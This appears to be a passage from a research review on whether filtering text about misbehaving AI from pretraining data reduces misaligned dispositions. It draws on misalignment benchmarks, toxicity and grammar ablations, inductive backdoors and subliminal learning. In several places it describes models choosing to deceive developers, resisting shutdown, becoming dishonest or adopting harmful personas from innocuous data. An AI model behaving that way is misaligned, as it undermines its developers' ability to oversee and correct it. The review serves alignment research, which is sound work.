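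The 0.5 is the weakest part of the formula, because a model that can't follow a scenario may choose by the wording of the options, and the aligned options may sound nicer. If models pick the misaligned option on only 20 percent of the questions they can't follow, a filtered model could keep an m of 44.7 percent, understand just 44 percent of the questions, and score 30.9 percent. The whole fall would then come from lost capability.

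Clues of this kind are common in multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the answer options from a set of four-option biology questions. For 32 percent of the questions, all three models picked the correct answer. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right less than 2 percent of the time. The misalignment questions may contain such clues too, even though a strong model agrees with the answer key.

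Filtering can also lower k by removing practice with the test format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology questions that remained after the team removed those with obvious clues. The filtered model stayed almost 10 points behind, so unfamiliarity with the format probably didn't cause its lower score. Tice and colleagues trained all their models on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the format is unlikely to explain their result either.

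### Answering as some other character

The Filtered model may understand what each action involves but have little idea of what an AI is. The base-model prompts open with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)". A model that has read almost nothing about AI has to base that role on something else, perhaps an office worker or the narrator of an advice column. If asked to design its own successor, it might then answer as a dutiful employee told to train a replacement, and do what the developers want.

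This would be a real change in m, since the model would choose differently on questions it understood. But removing neutral or favourable text about AI could cause it as easily as removing bad examples. The result would also depend on which character the model adopted instead. If the corpus were full of stories about scheming servants, removing text about AI might raise the misalignment rate.

The Unfiltered model reacts more strongly than the Filtered model to the words "AI assistant" in a system prompt. This result fits this explanation and the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis equally well, since both imply that those words carry less meaning for the Filtered model.

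Tice and colleagues also tried to give a model a good disposition in a role other than AI assistant. They wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a special token (a marker rather than an ordinary word) and added them to midtraining. When told it was this entity, the model had a lower misalignment rate than the Unfiltered model. They treat this as some evidence that a model can learn separate expectations for different characters. But they had also filtered the model's training data, which may explain some of the improvement.

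### The personality tests

Tice and colleagues gave their base models a personality test called TRAIT, and the results are the clearest sign that filtering affected more than the tendency to choose misaligned actions. The test has about 8,000 questions covering the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness, and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In one question, a user asks whether it is okay to destroy someone's business as payback. Two of the four answers suggest peaceful responses, and the other two recommend hacking and spreading rumours. A model that guessed at random would pick an answer that shows the trait half the time.

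The Filtered model scored higher on the dark traits than the Unfiltered model, which put it closer to chance. The team thinks this probably reflects a poor understanding of how an "AI system" should behave. The Filtered model was also closer to chance on the Big Five, though the differences between models were small.

The same filter made the base model score better on the misalignment questions and worse on the dark traits. If we took both scores at face value, we would conclude that text about AI makes a model more willing to deceive its developers but less willing to help with revenge. That is possible, since many stories show AIs that rebel against their makers, while ordinary articles describe chatbots that are polite to customers.

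The team's explanation accounts more simply for the personality scores, but it makes the misalignment scores harder to interpret. If the Filtered model hadn't learned how an AI should answer a question about revenge, it had probably learned even less about how one should answer a question about its own successor. Random guessing would have raised its misalignment rate, yet the rate fell. Either the model strongly favored aligned answers on the questions it understood, or its answers to the others depended on something other than chance, such as the wording of the options or the habits of another character.

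Post-training removed most of the differences in personality. The Unfiltered model still scored somewhat higher on psychopathy, but the team calls this result inconclusive.

### What the benchmark averages cover

Tice and colleagues tested their models' general abilities on seven benchmarks, where the Unfiltered model averaged 0.49 and the Filtered model 0.48. These scores are good evidence that filtering did not damage the model broadly, but we can infer little from them about whether the model could follow the misalignment scenarios.

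The benchmarks cover general knowledge, school science, arithmetic, physical common sense, obscure facts, following instructions and handling the letters in words. A model could do well on all of these without knowing why an AI's developers might want to shut it down. MMLU, the general knowledge test, has 57 subjects. Suppose one of them depended entirely on knowledge of AI, and filtering cut the score on it from 53 percent to the 25 percent that guessing would give. If each subject counted equally, the MMLU score would fall by half a point and the average of the seven benchmarks by 0.07 points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

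The two models differed most on the test of letters in words, where the Filtered model scored 0.28 and the Unfiltered model 0.33. Text about AI would not obviously help with spelling, so the difference may be due to chance or to other text that the filter removed.

The benchmark scores also come from the post-trained models, whereas the 13.8-point gap was between base models. If some of the example conversations in post-training taught the Filtered model what an AI assistant is, it had recovered some of the missing knowledge before the benchmarks were run.

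### The reversal after post-training

The reversal after post-training is the hardest result to explain as a simple transfer of dispositions from text to model. The model with extra text about misbehaving AI throughout training ended up with a lower rate than the Unfiltered model (26.9 against 34.9 percent on the Articles questions). Its rate was also lower under all three system prompts the team tried, and on the Textbook questions.

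Those two figures come from tests without a system prompt. The team told the base models that they were AIs, so for a fair comparison the table uses the post-trained results with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant". All figures are misalignment rates in percent.

| Model | Articles, base | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, base | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
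| Filtered | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Misalignment text throughout training | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 41.3 |
| Misalignment text in continued pretraining only | 73.5 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |

Post-training hardly changed the Unfiltered model's rates and slightly raised the Filtered model's. It lowered the rates of all three models with added misalignment text by 18 to 26 points. On the Textbook questions, the Unfiltered model and the model with misalignment text throughout training both started at about 40 percent, but post-training lowered the Unfiltered model's rate by less than 1 point and the other model's by 21.

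The table supports only part of the team's suggestion that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. The models trained on the text late improved by about as many points as the model trained on it throughout, so early exposure doesn't seem to be necessary for a large improvement. The late-exposure models ended with higher rates because they started with much higher ones.

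Better understanding could explain why all three improved so much. The added documents put AIs in situations like those in the test and explained why the AI chose one action over the other. A model trained on them may have learned to follow such scenarios and tell the two options apart, which would raise k in the formula. Post-training could then lower m on a larger share of the questions. A base model that scores near 50 percent might be guessing on every question, or it might understand every question and choose each kind of action half the time. Both models would get the same score, but post-training may affect them very differently.

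### Toxic text and toxicity detection

Earlier research on toxic language found that filtering can make a model both less likely to produce toxic text and worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text after removing documents that a classifier rated as toxic. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. The team had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing identification, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed.

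The strictest filter kept only 61 percent of the data and lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7 percent. Having less data could account for that drop. But Longpre and colleagues also trained a model after removing the *least* toxic 8 percent of the documents. That model was the best at identifying toxicity on every dataset and did 1.7 percent better on question answering than the model trained on everything. Losing data can't explain an improvement, so the mix of documents must have mattered too, unless the improvement was due to chance.

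In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) then asked whether a model that recognises toxicity better is easier to make polite. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, the web corpus filtered with a list of "bad" words, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, with two training runs at each level. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so any harm could not come from having less clean text.

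They then tried to reduce toxicity by telling the models in the prompt to be respectful, and by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity along a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. They also tested supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the models' responses to one set of prompts.

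| Method | No 4chan text | 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Adding 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but after each of these treatments, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. As with the reversal, the apparent effect of the text depends on whether researchers test the model before or after treatment.

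The explanation offered by Li and colleagues concerns how a model stores concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The team defines the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here v is the direction for each concept, scaled to length 1. The value ranges from 0, when a concept has a direction of its own, to 1, when it shares its direction completely with another concept. If a corpus contains little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the directions for unrelated concepts, so that suppressing toxicity also damages other abilities.

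To test this, the team trained a tiny network to store 12 patterns in only 4 dimensions. A group of patterns was highly entangled when it was rare in the training data, and became less so as it grew more common. In the full-sized models, the team tried to read toxicity from the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between words. On average, these readings were only about 1 percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the one trained with none. But the model with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and steering acts on those heads.

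The steering results are stronger than expected from the overall difference in readability. Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan text gave a toxicity score of 16.3, while medium steering of the clean model gave 28.3 and did more damage to its predictions of ordinary text. But training with 4chan text improved the score after supervised fine-tuning by less than 2 points, and its benefit under steering shrank once it made up more than 10 percent of the training data. The models with more 4chan text had also trained on more text overall.

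Tice and colleagues cite this research to explain their reversal, and their post-training did include DPO, which gained much more from the toxic text than supervised fine-tuning did. But insults are easier to recognise than a plan to deceive developers, and nobody has shown that text about misbehaving AI gives a model a clearer internal representation of misalignment, or that such a representation caused the reversal.

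### Filtering for knowledge and filtering for behaviour

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a related problem with harmful requests. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. Each model then went through safety training, followed by training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The model pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 percent for the model pretrained on all the text.

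Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text fails to learn how to respond to it. The rate fell to 33.6 percent when they added harmful text rewritten in an educational style to the safe text, and to 20 percent when they also added invented refusals and moral lessons. However, keeping only the text rated 0 also removes a lot of harmless material, which they warn can reduce a model's factual knowledge. The 5-point rise may therefore have causes other than a lack of unsafe examples.

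O'Brien and colleagues found the opposite for dangerous biology, where filtered models still lacked the knowledge after a good deal of adversarial fine-tuning. They suggest the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't supply it. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, and a model can learn them from many kinds of text. It may also need to understand bad behaviour to resist it.

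When O'Brien and colleagues test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, they want to find ignorance, but in a test of dispositions, ignorance lowers k and makes the score harder to interpret. A method that can show that a filter removed knowledge may therefore fail to show that it removed a disposition.

They tested their idea by attacking two of the models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, but much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The two models had similar general abilities, so a broad loss of capability probably doesn't explain the results.

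The evidence is thin. Both models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to large ones. The grading also mixed disposition with capability, because a language model scored each answer on both whether it tried to comply and how well it succeeded. A willing but incompetent model would get a lower score than an equally willing one that gave useful instructions.

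Their hypothesis is about whether filtering makes a lasting safeguard, not whether the removed text influenced a disposition. Text about AI could have raised the Unfiltered base model's misalignment rate even if a filtered model can acquire the same disposition from other sources. Tice and colleagues found a smaller gap after post-training, which is compatible with both claims.

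## Can a model learn a pattern when every direct example is removed?

A filtered model can still acquire a disposition only if the remaining text teaches it. Researchers have studied this most closely for grammar, because they can define a grammatical pattern exactly and write a program that finds most sentences containing it. If a model still learns the pattern after those sentences are removed, it probably did so from indirect evidence, meaning text that helps a model learn the pattern without containing an example of it.

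The tests use minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing succeeds half the time. The model doesn't have to follow a scenario or play the role of an AI, so the test works even on very small models.

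### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" comes before a plural noun. They found that the construction is rare, with 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, or about 0.02 percent of the utterances.

The researchers trained small models on a corpus with and without phrases like "a beautiful five days". A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, one with the words in the wrong order ("a five beautiful days") and three with a word missing. Guessing on all four comparisons would succeed 6.25 percent of the time. Models trained on the full corpus were right about 70 percent of the time, and models trained without the examples were right 47 percent of the time, keeping almost two thirds of the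 advantage over guessing.

Examples that the filter missed are unlikely to explain how models learned the construction. In a final check, the filter caught 17 of 18 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, and the one it missed contained an apparent typo. To test what a few hundred missed examples could do, the researchers replaced 300 of the real phrases with a scrambled version such as "five beautiful a days", which made almost no difference to the scores. When they replaced all the real phrases, the models learned the scrambled order but got only 37 percent of its test items right. Models trained without any known examples of the real construction did better than that on it, so the rest of the corpus must support the real construction in a way it doesn't support the scrambled one.

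Misra and Mahowald then removed related phrases as well, including ones that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "Five miles is a long way to go". Models trained without these phrases or the construction itself gave the correct test phrases 36.5 percent lower probability on average. Removing much more text at random did less damage. But removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most similar to the construction, had almost no effect beyond that of removing the construction. Researchers therefore can't rely on intuition to tell which text serves as indirect evidence.

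The related phrases mattered much less when the direct examples were still in the corpus. An experiment that removed only the related phrases would have found a small effect and could have missed most of what a model can learn from them.

Patil and colleagues (2024) tested more patterns with the same approach, which they called filtered corpus training. They used a Wikipedia corpus of about 83 million words and removed the direct examples of 15 grammatical phenomena, one phenomenon at a time. The models generally became only modestly worse at judging grammaticality. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which sets out the same method, calls this effect "quite low" and concludes that models can form sophisticated generalisations from indirect evidence alone. These experiments showed that the remaining text was enough for models to learn the patterns, but they didn't identify which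 sentences in it mattered.

### Finding the sentences that matter

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for those sentences with influence functions. For a training sentence i, the estimated effect of removing it is

change in test error ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training sentences. The gradient gᵢ describes how the model's error on sentence i would respond to a small change in each weight, and q is the corresponding gradient for its error on the test. If the same changes in weights reduce both errors, the result tends to be positive, so removing the sentence should increase the test error. H describes how sharply the average training error rises as the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse gives less importance to changes that would greatly increase the error on the rest of the corpus.

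The test error has to vary smoothly for this to work, and accuracy doesn't, because it jumps whenever an answer flips from wrong to right. Dai and colleagues therefore used the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and defined the error on a pair as

−log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ))

This error is large when the model favours the wrong sentence and close to zero when it strongly favours the right one. H is too big to compute exactly for a language model, so they used an approximation. They also adjusted the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

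The estimates might be wrong, so the researchers tested them by retraining. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each with different starting weights. For each model and each of the 15 phenomena studied by Patil and colleagues, they ranked the training sentences by influence, set aside the direct examples, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They trained a new model from the same starting weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order. For comparison, they trained another after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They tested every model on minimal pairs not used in the ranking.

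Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all 75 comparisons. Averaged over the five models, the additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences influential for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by only 0.3.

Five phenomena had at least 60,000 direct examples, so for these the researchers could also remove an equal number of direct examples. The table shows the average percent accuracy after each removal.

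| Test example | Nothing removed | Random | Influential indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman cleans (not "women cleans") | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 92.3 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer (not "suffers") | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't appear (not "don't") | 90.1 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina (not "smiled") | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
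| No man has revealed more than 5 forks (not "at least") | 74.6 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 71.3 |

Removing direct examples did less harm than removing indirect ones in every row. But the researchers picked the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random, so this doesn't show that a typical direct example teaches the model less than a typical indirect one. Many direct examples also stayed in the corpus. The 60,000 they removed were 87 percent of the total for the sentence about Natalie, but 13 percent for the one about the sketch.

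Direct examples were more common near the top of the influence rankings than in the corpus as a whole. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", direct examples made up 1.2 percent of the corpus but 90 percent of the 100 most influential sentences. Indirect sentences still made up most of the top 60,000 for every phenomenon because the corpus contains far more of them.

For five phenomena with some of the largest losses, accuracy after the removal was below 50 percent, and for two of them it was below 7 percent. A model that simply didn't know the rule would score about 50 percent, so these models strongly preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Dai and colleagues caution that for patterns the original models had barely learned, the removal may just have shifted preferences tied to the templates that generated the test sentences.

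### Where the filter draws the line

Some of the "indirect" sentences contained the pattern being tested. In the test for agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, the filter removed a sentence only if the noun was one of 450 words used in the test. "Products" wasn't one of them, so a sentence containing "those products" stayed in the corpus, and Dai and colleagues counted it as indirect evidence.

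Patil and colleagues designed this filter to test whether a model can apply agreement learned from some nouns to others, so "those products" counts as indirect evidence in their experiment. In a test of whether a model can learn agreement without any examples of it, the same phrase would be an example that the filter left in, even though its effect on the model would be the same.

This ambiguity doesn't explain the main result. Patil and colleagues designed three of the 15 filters this way, and the three phenomena they target are among the five with the smallest additional losses. Excluding those three raises the median additional loss from about 12 points to about 17. But the researchers did not check a sample of the indirect sentences by hand, so the filters may have missed other direct examples.

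The result can depend heavily on which sentences count as direct examples. Sindlinger and colleagues tested their models on the same type of minimal pair that Patil and colleagues had used for one of their 15 phenomena. In these pairs, a word like "themselves" has to agree with a noun on the other side of a relative clause, as in "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves". Patil and colleagues removed only sentences with that whole structure, about one in 10,000, so their models could still learn from sentences like "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that contained a word like "themselves", and accuracy in their largest models fell from 75 percent to 49.9 percent, about the level of guessing.

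Both groups could say they had removed the direct examples. But under the narrow definition, a model could still learn from "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", while under the broad one it never trained on the word "themselves". A finding about whether models need direct examples therefore depends on how researchers define an example.

Even when a grammatical pattern is precisely defined, a filter can miss many examples of it. Sindlinger and colleagues hand-labelled 100 sentences for each of two filters. Recall was 78 percent for the filter targeting sentences such as "There are few cars" and 62 percent for the one targeting questions such as "Which girls ran?". Parsing errors on corrupted text caused most of the misses. Filtering lowered their largest model's accuracy on the first pattern only from 98.1 to 91.3 percent. They suspect that accuracy stayed high partly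 because some examples survived the filter and partly because the pattern is easy to learn.

### Generalisation or leftover word patterns

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found much weaker learning from indirect evidence. They inserted sentences with invented words into a 16-million-word Wikipedia corpus instead of removing sentences. Each invented word appeared in up to 100 inserted sentences, and the model had to use it correctly in a test.

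Suppose a model is tested on whether an invented name goes with "has devoted herself" or "has devoted himself". Direct evidence is the correct test sentence itself. Closer indirect evidence has the same structure but different words, as in "is painting herself". More distant indirect evidence shows the name's gender in another structure, as in "judges her work". The models learned from the direct evidence, but for some of the seven phenomena they failed even with the closer indirect evidence, and the more distant kind rarely helped.

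Given this result, Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether models in the filtering studies had generalised or had relied on leftover co-occurrences, meaning words that still tend to appear near each other in the filtered corpus. For example, a model could learn that "themselves" often follows a plural noun without learning that it has to agree with the subject. That would be enough to get some minimal pairs right and keep the score modestly above chance.

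Their results partly support the doubt. At their two largest corpus sizes (1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens), filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four patterns. But they chose these patterns because a model seemed likely to need specific examples to learn them, and they trained only one pair of models for each pattern and corpus size. The failures show that indirect evidence is sometimes too weak to teach a pattern, but they don't show what the models in the other studies had learned.

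Misra and Mahowald's result is harder to attribute to simple word statistics, because models that only count sequences of two or four words got none of the items right. But some of the learning did come from a simple pattern. In their corpus, adjectives followed "a" or "an" almost 15 times as often as numbers did, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When they made the two equally common in that position, both the language models and the models that count four-word sequences gave the construction a lower probability.

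Dai and colleagues tested a cruder version of the same explanation by removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test. For most phenomena, this did little more harm than removing random sentences. The influential sentences differed from random ones more in structure than in vocabulary. In the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, they met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. This rules out shared vocabulary as the main explanation, but not co-occurrence. The sentence about ESPN's personalities could teach a model a rule about subjects or just to put "themselves" after a plural.

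The negative result also concerns a different kind of learning. Oba and colleagues tested whether a model could work out a property of a new word from at most 100 sentences and then apply it. A filtering study usually tests familiar words, and the model has to apply a rule that many thousands of other sentences may support. A model could fail the first test and still pass the second. Oba and colleagues also trained very small models, and they limit their conclusion to that scale.

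Models probably learn some patterns from a few word associations and others as general rules drawn from many kinds of sentence. This affects how much text a filtering ablation would have to remove. A somewhat broader filter could eliminate a few word associations, but a filter of any reasonable size may fail to prevent a model from learning a general rule.

### What this implies for dispositions

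If a team removes text about misbehaving AI and the misalignment rate stays the same, the model may have learned the tendency from other text, such as stories about disloyal servants and corrupt officials. Removing only those stories might also change little, just as removing phrases like "a few days" mattered less when the direct examples remained. The team would have to remove both kinds of text to find out whether each was making up for the loss of the other.

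The team would also have to decide which documents count as direct examples. If the target is text about AI, a fable about a clay servant who turns on his maker is indirect evidence, and a model that learns treachery from it has generalised. Under Tice and colleagues' broader definition, which isn't limited to machines, the fable is a direct example that the filter missed. Two teams using these different definitions could train identical models on identical corpora, and one would report that the disposition doesn't depend on text about AI, while the other would report that its filter had failed.

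Filtering can also distort a test simply by removing words the test uses from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues found this with a standard grammar test in which the ungrammatical sentence contains a word such as "ever", as in "Many skateboards ever roll". Their filter had removed every sentence with "ever", so the filtered model gave the ungrammatical sentence a low probability because the word was unfamiliar, not because the grammar was wrong. At one corpus size, its accuracy was 63.0 percent, compared with 47.3 percent for the model trained on the full corpus. A misalignment test that compares the probabilities of whole answers could have the same fault, because a filtered model will tend to give misaligned answers lower probabilities if they use more of the filtered vocabulary, whatever its disposition.

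In principle, researchers could use Dai and colleagues' method to look for indirect evidence of a disposition. They would rank documents by their influence on a model's misaligned answers, set aside those about AI, remove the most influential of the rest and retrain. This could show whether passages like the one about the thirsty man and the snake contribute to a model's self-preservation. The obstacle is the amount of compute required. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models in about 5,700 GPU-hours, less than a third of what Tice and colleagues used for a single model.

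The step from grammar to dispositions still rests on analogy. Nearly all edited English follows the same rules of agreement, so almost any sentence with a subject and a verb is evidence for them. Text about how agents behave is not consistent in this way. A corpus contains both loyal and treacherous servants, and a model has to learn which behaviour goes with which character. Indirect evidence could therefore be weaker for a disposition than for a grammatical rule. For example, a model might learn about betrayal from stories about people and still not expect it of an AI.

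It could also be stronger, because a large model can learn from less closely related text than the small models in these studies can. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the influential documents for larger models shared fewer words with the test. A large model may also infer facts and characters that don't appear in any document, which the minimal pairs don't test.

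## Can a model infer a removed fact or character from harmless text?

A language model can learn a fact that appears in none of its training documents by combining clues from many of them. This is called out-of-context inference because the clues are not in the model's prompt. Blocklists and classifiers judge documents one at a time, so they can keep a set of individually harmless documents that together imply what the filter was meant to remove.

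### Paris from a list of distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used harmless facts as stand-ins to test whether a model could recover a dangerous fact after developers had censored every statement of it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the documents stated this. The team left out known cities within 2,000 km of Paris and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

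There were five such places, with about 5,000 training examples for each. When asked which city a name stood for, the fine-tuned models were right 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for random guessing among the five. The models could also often tell the local food from dishes of neighbouring countries, without writing out any reasoning first.

The other four tasks were more abstract. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5.

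| Task | What each training example shows | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction from an unnamed city to a known one | The city | Named it 56 percent of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a particular coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models showed which of two similar biases they had trained on |
| Functions | An input and output of an unknown function | Its definition | Defined most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
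| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of unknown values (each 0 or 1) is odd or even | Each value | Gave the correct value a probability of 80 percent on average |

Treutlein and colleagues trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage was in what it inferred. The team cautions that the two models may differ in more than size. But if larger models infer more from the same text, a filtering ablation on a small model will underestimate what a large one can recover.

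The team also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model did worse on every task and essentially failed on three. So researchers can't find out what a corpus implies by showing a model some of the documents and asking.

The models in these experiments already knew a great deal about Paris from pretraining, and they inferred only that a new name referred to it. If a filter had removed every document about Paris, the models could not have matched the distances to a city they knew, although they might still have located the city on a map. So the experiment shows that a model can infer a missing link between two things, which is easier than inferring a missing subject.

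Later research found similar abilities in other models, along with a tendency to infer too much. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five models and found that they learn to associate a fact with an implication from a few examples, whether or not the two are related. If most of the machines left in a filtered corpus appear in stories with villains, a model might come to expect villainy from machines, even if those machines do nothing wrong.

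### Characters assembled from harmless facts

Models can infer characters as well as facts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on biographical facts that were individually harmless but together matched a notorious historical figure, and the model adopted that figure's harmful persona. This is the closest test of a filter that judges documents one at a time, because such a filter would have kept every fact. As in the Paris example, though, the model could recognise the figure only because its pretraining data described him.

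Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran a similar test with political identity. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed a moderation check. They trained another model on 100 music questions, answered in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country.

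The researchers then asked open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer. The economics model gave one 28 percent of the time, and the music model 51 percent.

Several controls support the claim that the models had picked up an identity. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved the model to the left on most topics. Questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, produced almost no change, and accuracy on school mathematics stayed within 1 point. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but by much less. A model trained on snobbish praise of classical music shifted less consistently, perhaps because snobbery about music has no obvious political leaning.

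But part of the change was evidently a greater tendency to give extreme answers of any kind, which identity doesn't explain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invited hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views.

A person reading all 100 music answers would probably notice whose voice they were in, but a filter checking a single country song recommendation would not. Checking documents in groups may therefore help, but it can also fail. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,575 small, ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 datasets correctly predicted a behaviour the data caused 63 percent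 of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was correct 86 percent of the time.

Ye and colleagues chose these datasets partly because their effects were hard to predict, so the figures don't show how often ordinary data has hidden effects. But such effects do occur by accident. They cite an Anthropic report that a dataset for teaching business skills made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

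### Good behaviour in the wrong context

A model sometimes learns a behaviour from examples where it is appropriate and repeats it where it isn't. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers in which choosing by sex is normal, such as deciding which animals to breed. They then asked the models about equal treatment of men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent, depending on the model. Training on advice to keep and share research data had a similar but smaller effect on answers to questions about users' private data.

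A language model checked every training answer and removed the few it flagged as misaligned, usually less than 1 percent. A stricter check of the same kind would have made little difference, because the remaining answers answered their questions well.

The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably made the effect larger. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The effect was also narrow, since no model gave misaligned answers more than 2 percent of the time on a standard set of questions for broad misalignment. Adding good answers from the affected subject to the training data reliably helped, but adding general safety examples did not.

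The same could happen with text about people. Career guides tell employees who fear for their jobs to make themselves hard to replace and to keep their plans to themselves. This is reasonable advice for a person, but an AI that followed it when its developers wanted to replace it would be misaligned. Neither a filter for text about AI nor a sensible filter for harmful text would remove a career guide. The experiment makes this kind of transfer plausible, but nobody has tested it for career advice.

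### Traits carried by unrelated data

A trait can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though a filter had removed explicit references to the animal. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code and written reasoning from misaligned teachers.

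Filtering by content would not work if web text behaved like this, but the effect depends heavily on the teacher and student being copies of the same model before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output tends to move its weights in the same direction as the other's, whatever the output is about. Training on the same numbers has no such effect when the models start from different weights.

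Later experiments have mostly supported this condition while showing that it isn't absolute:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) tried to pass on a skill at counting letters. A student with a different base model reached 9.5 percent accuracy, compared with 9.3 percent for a control.
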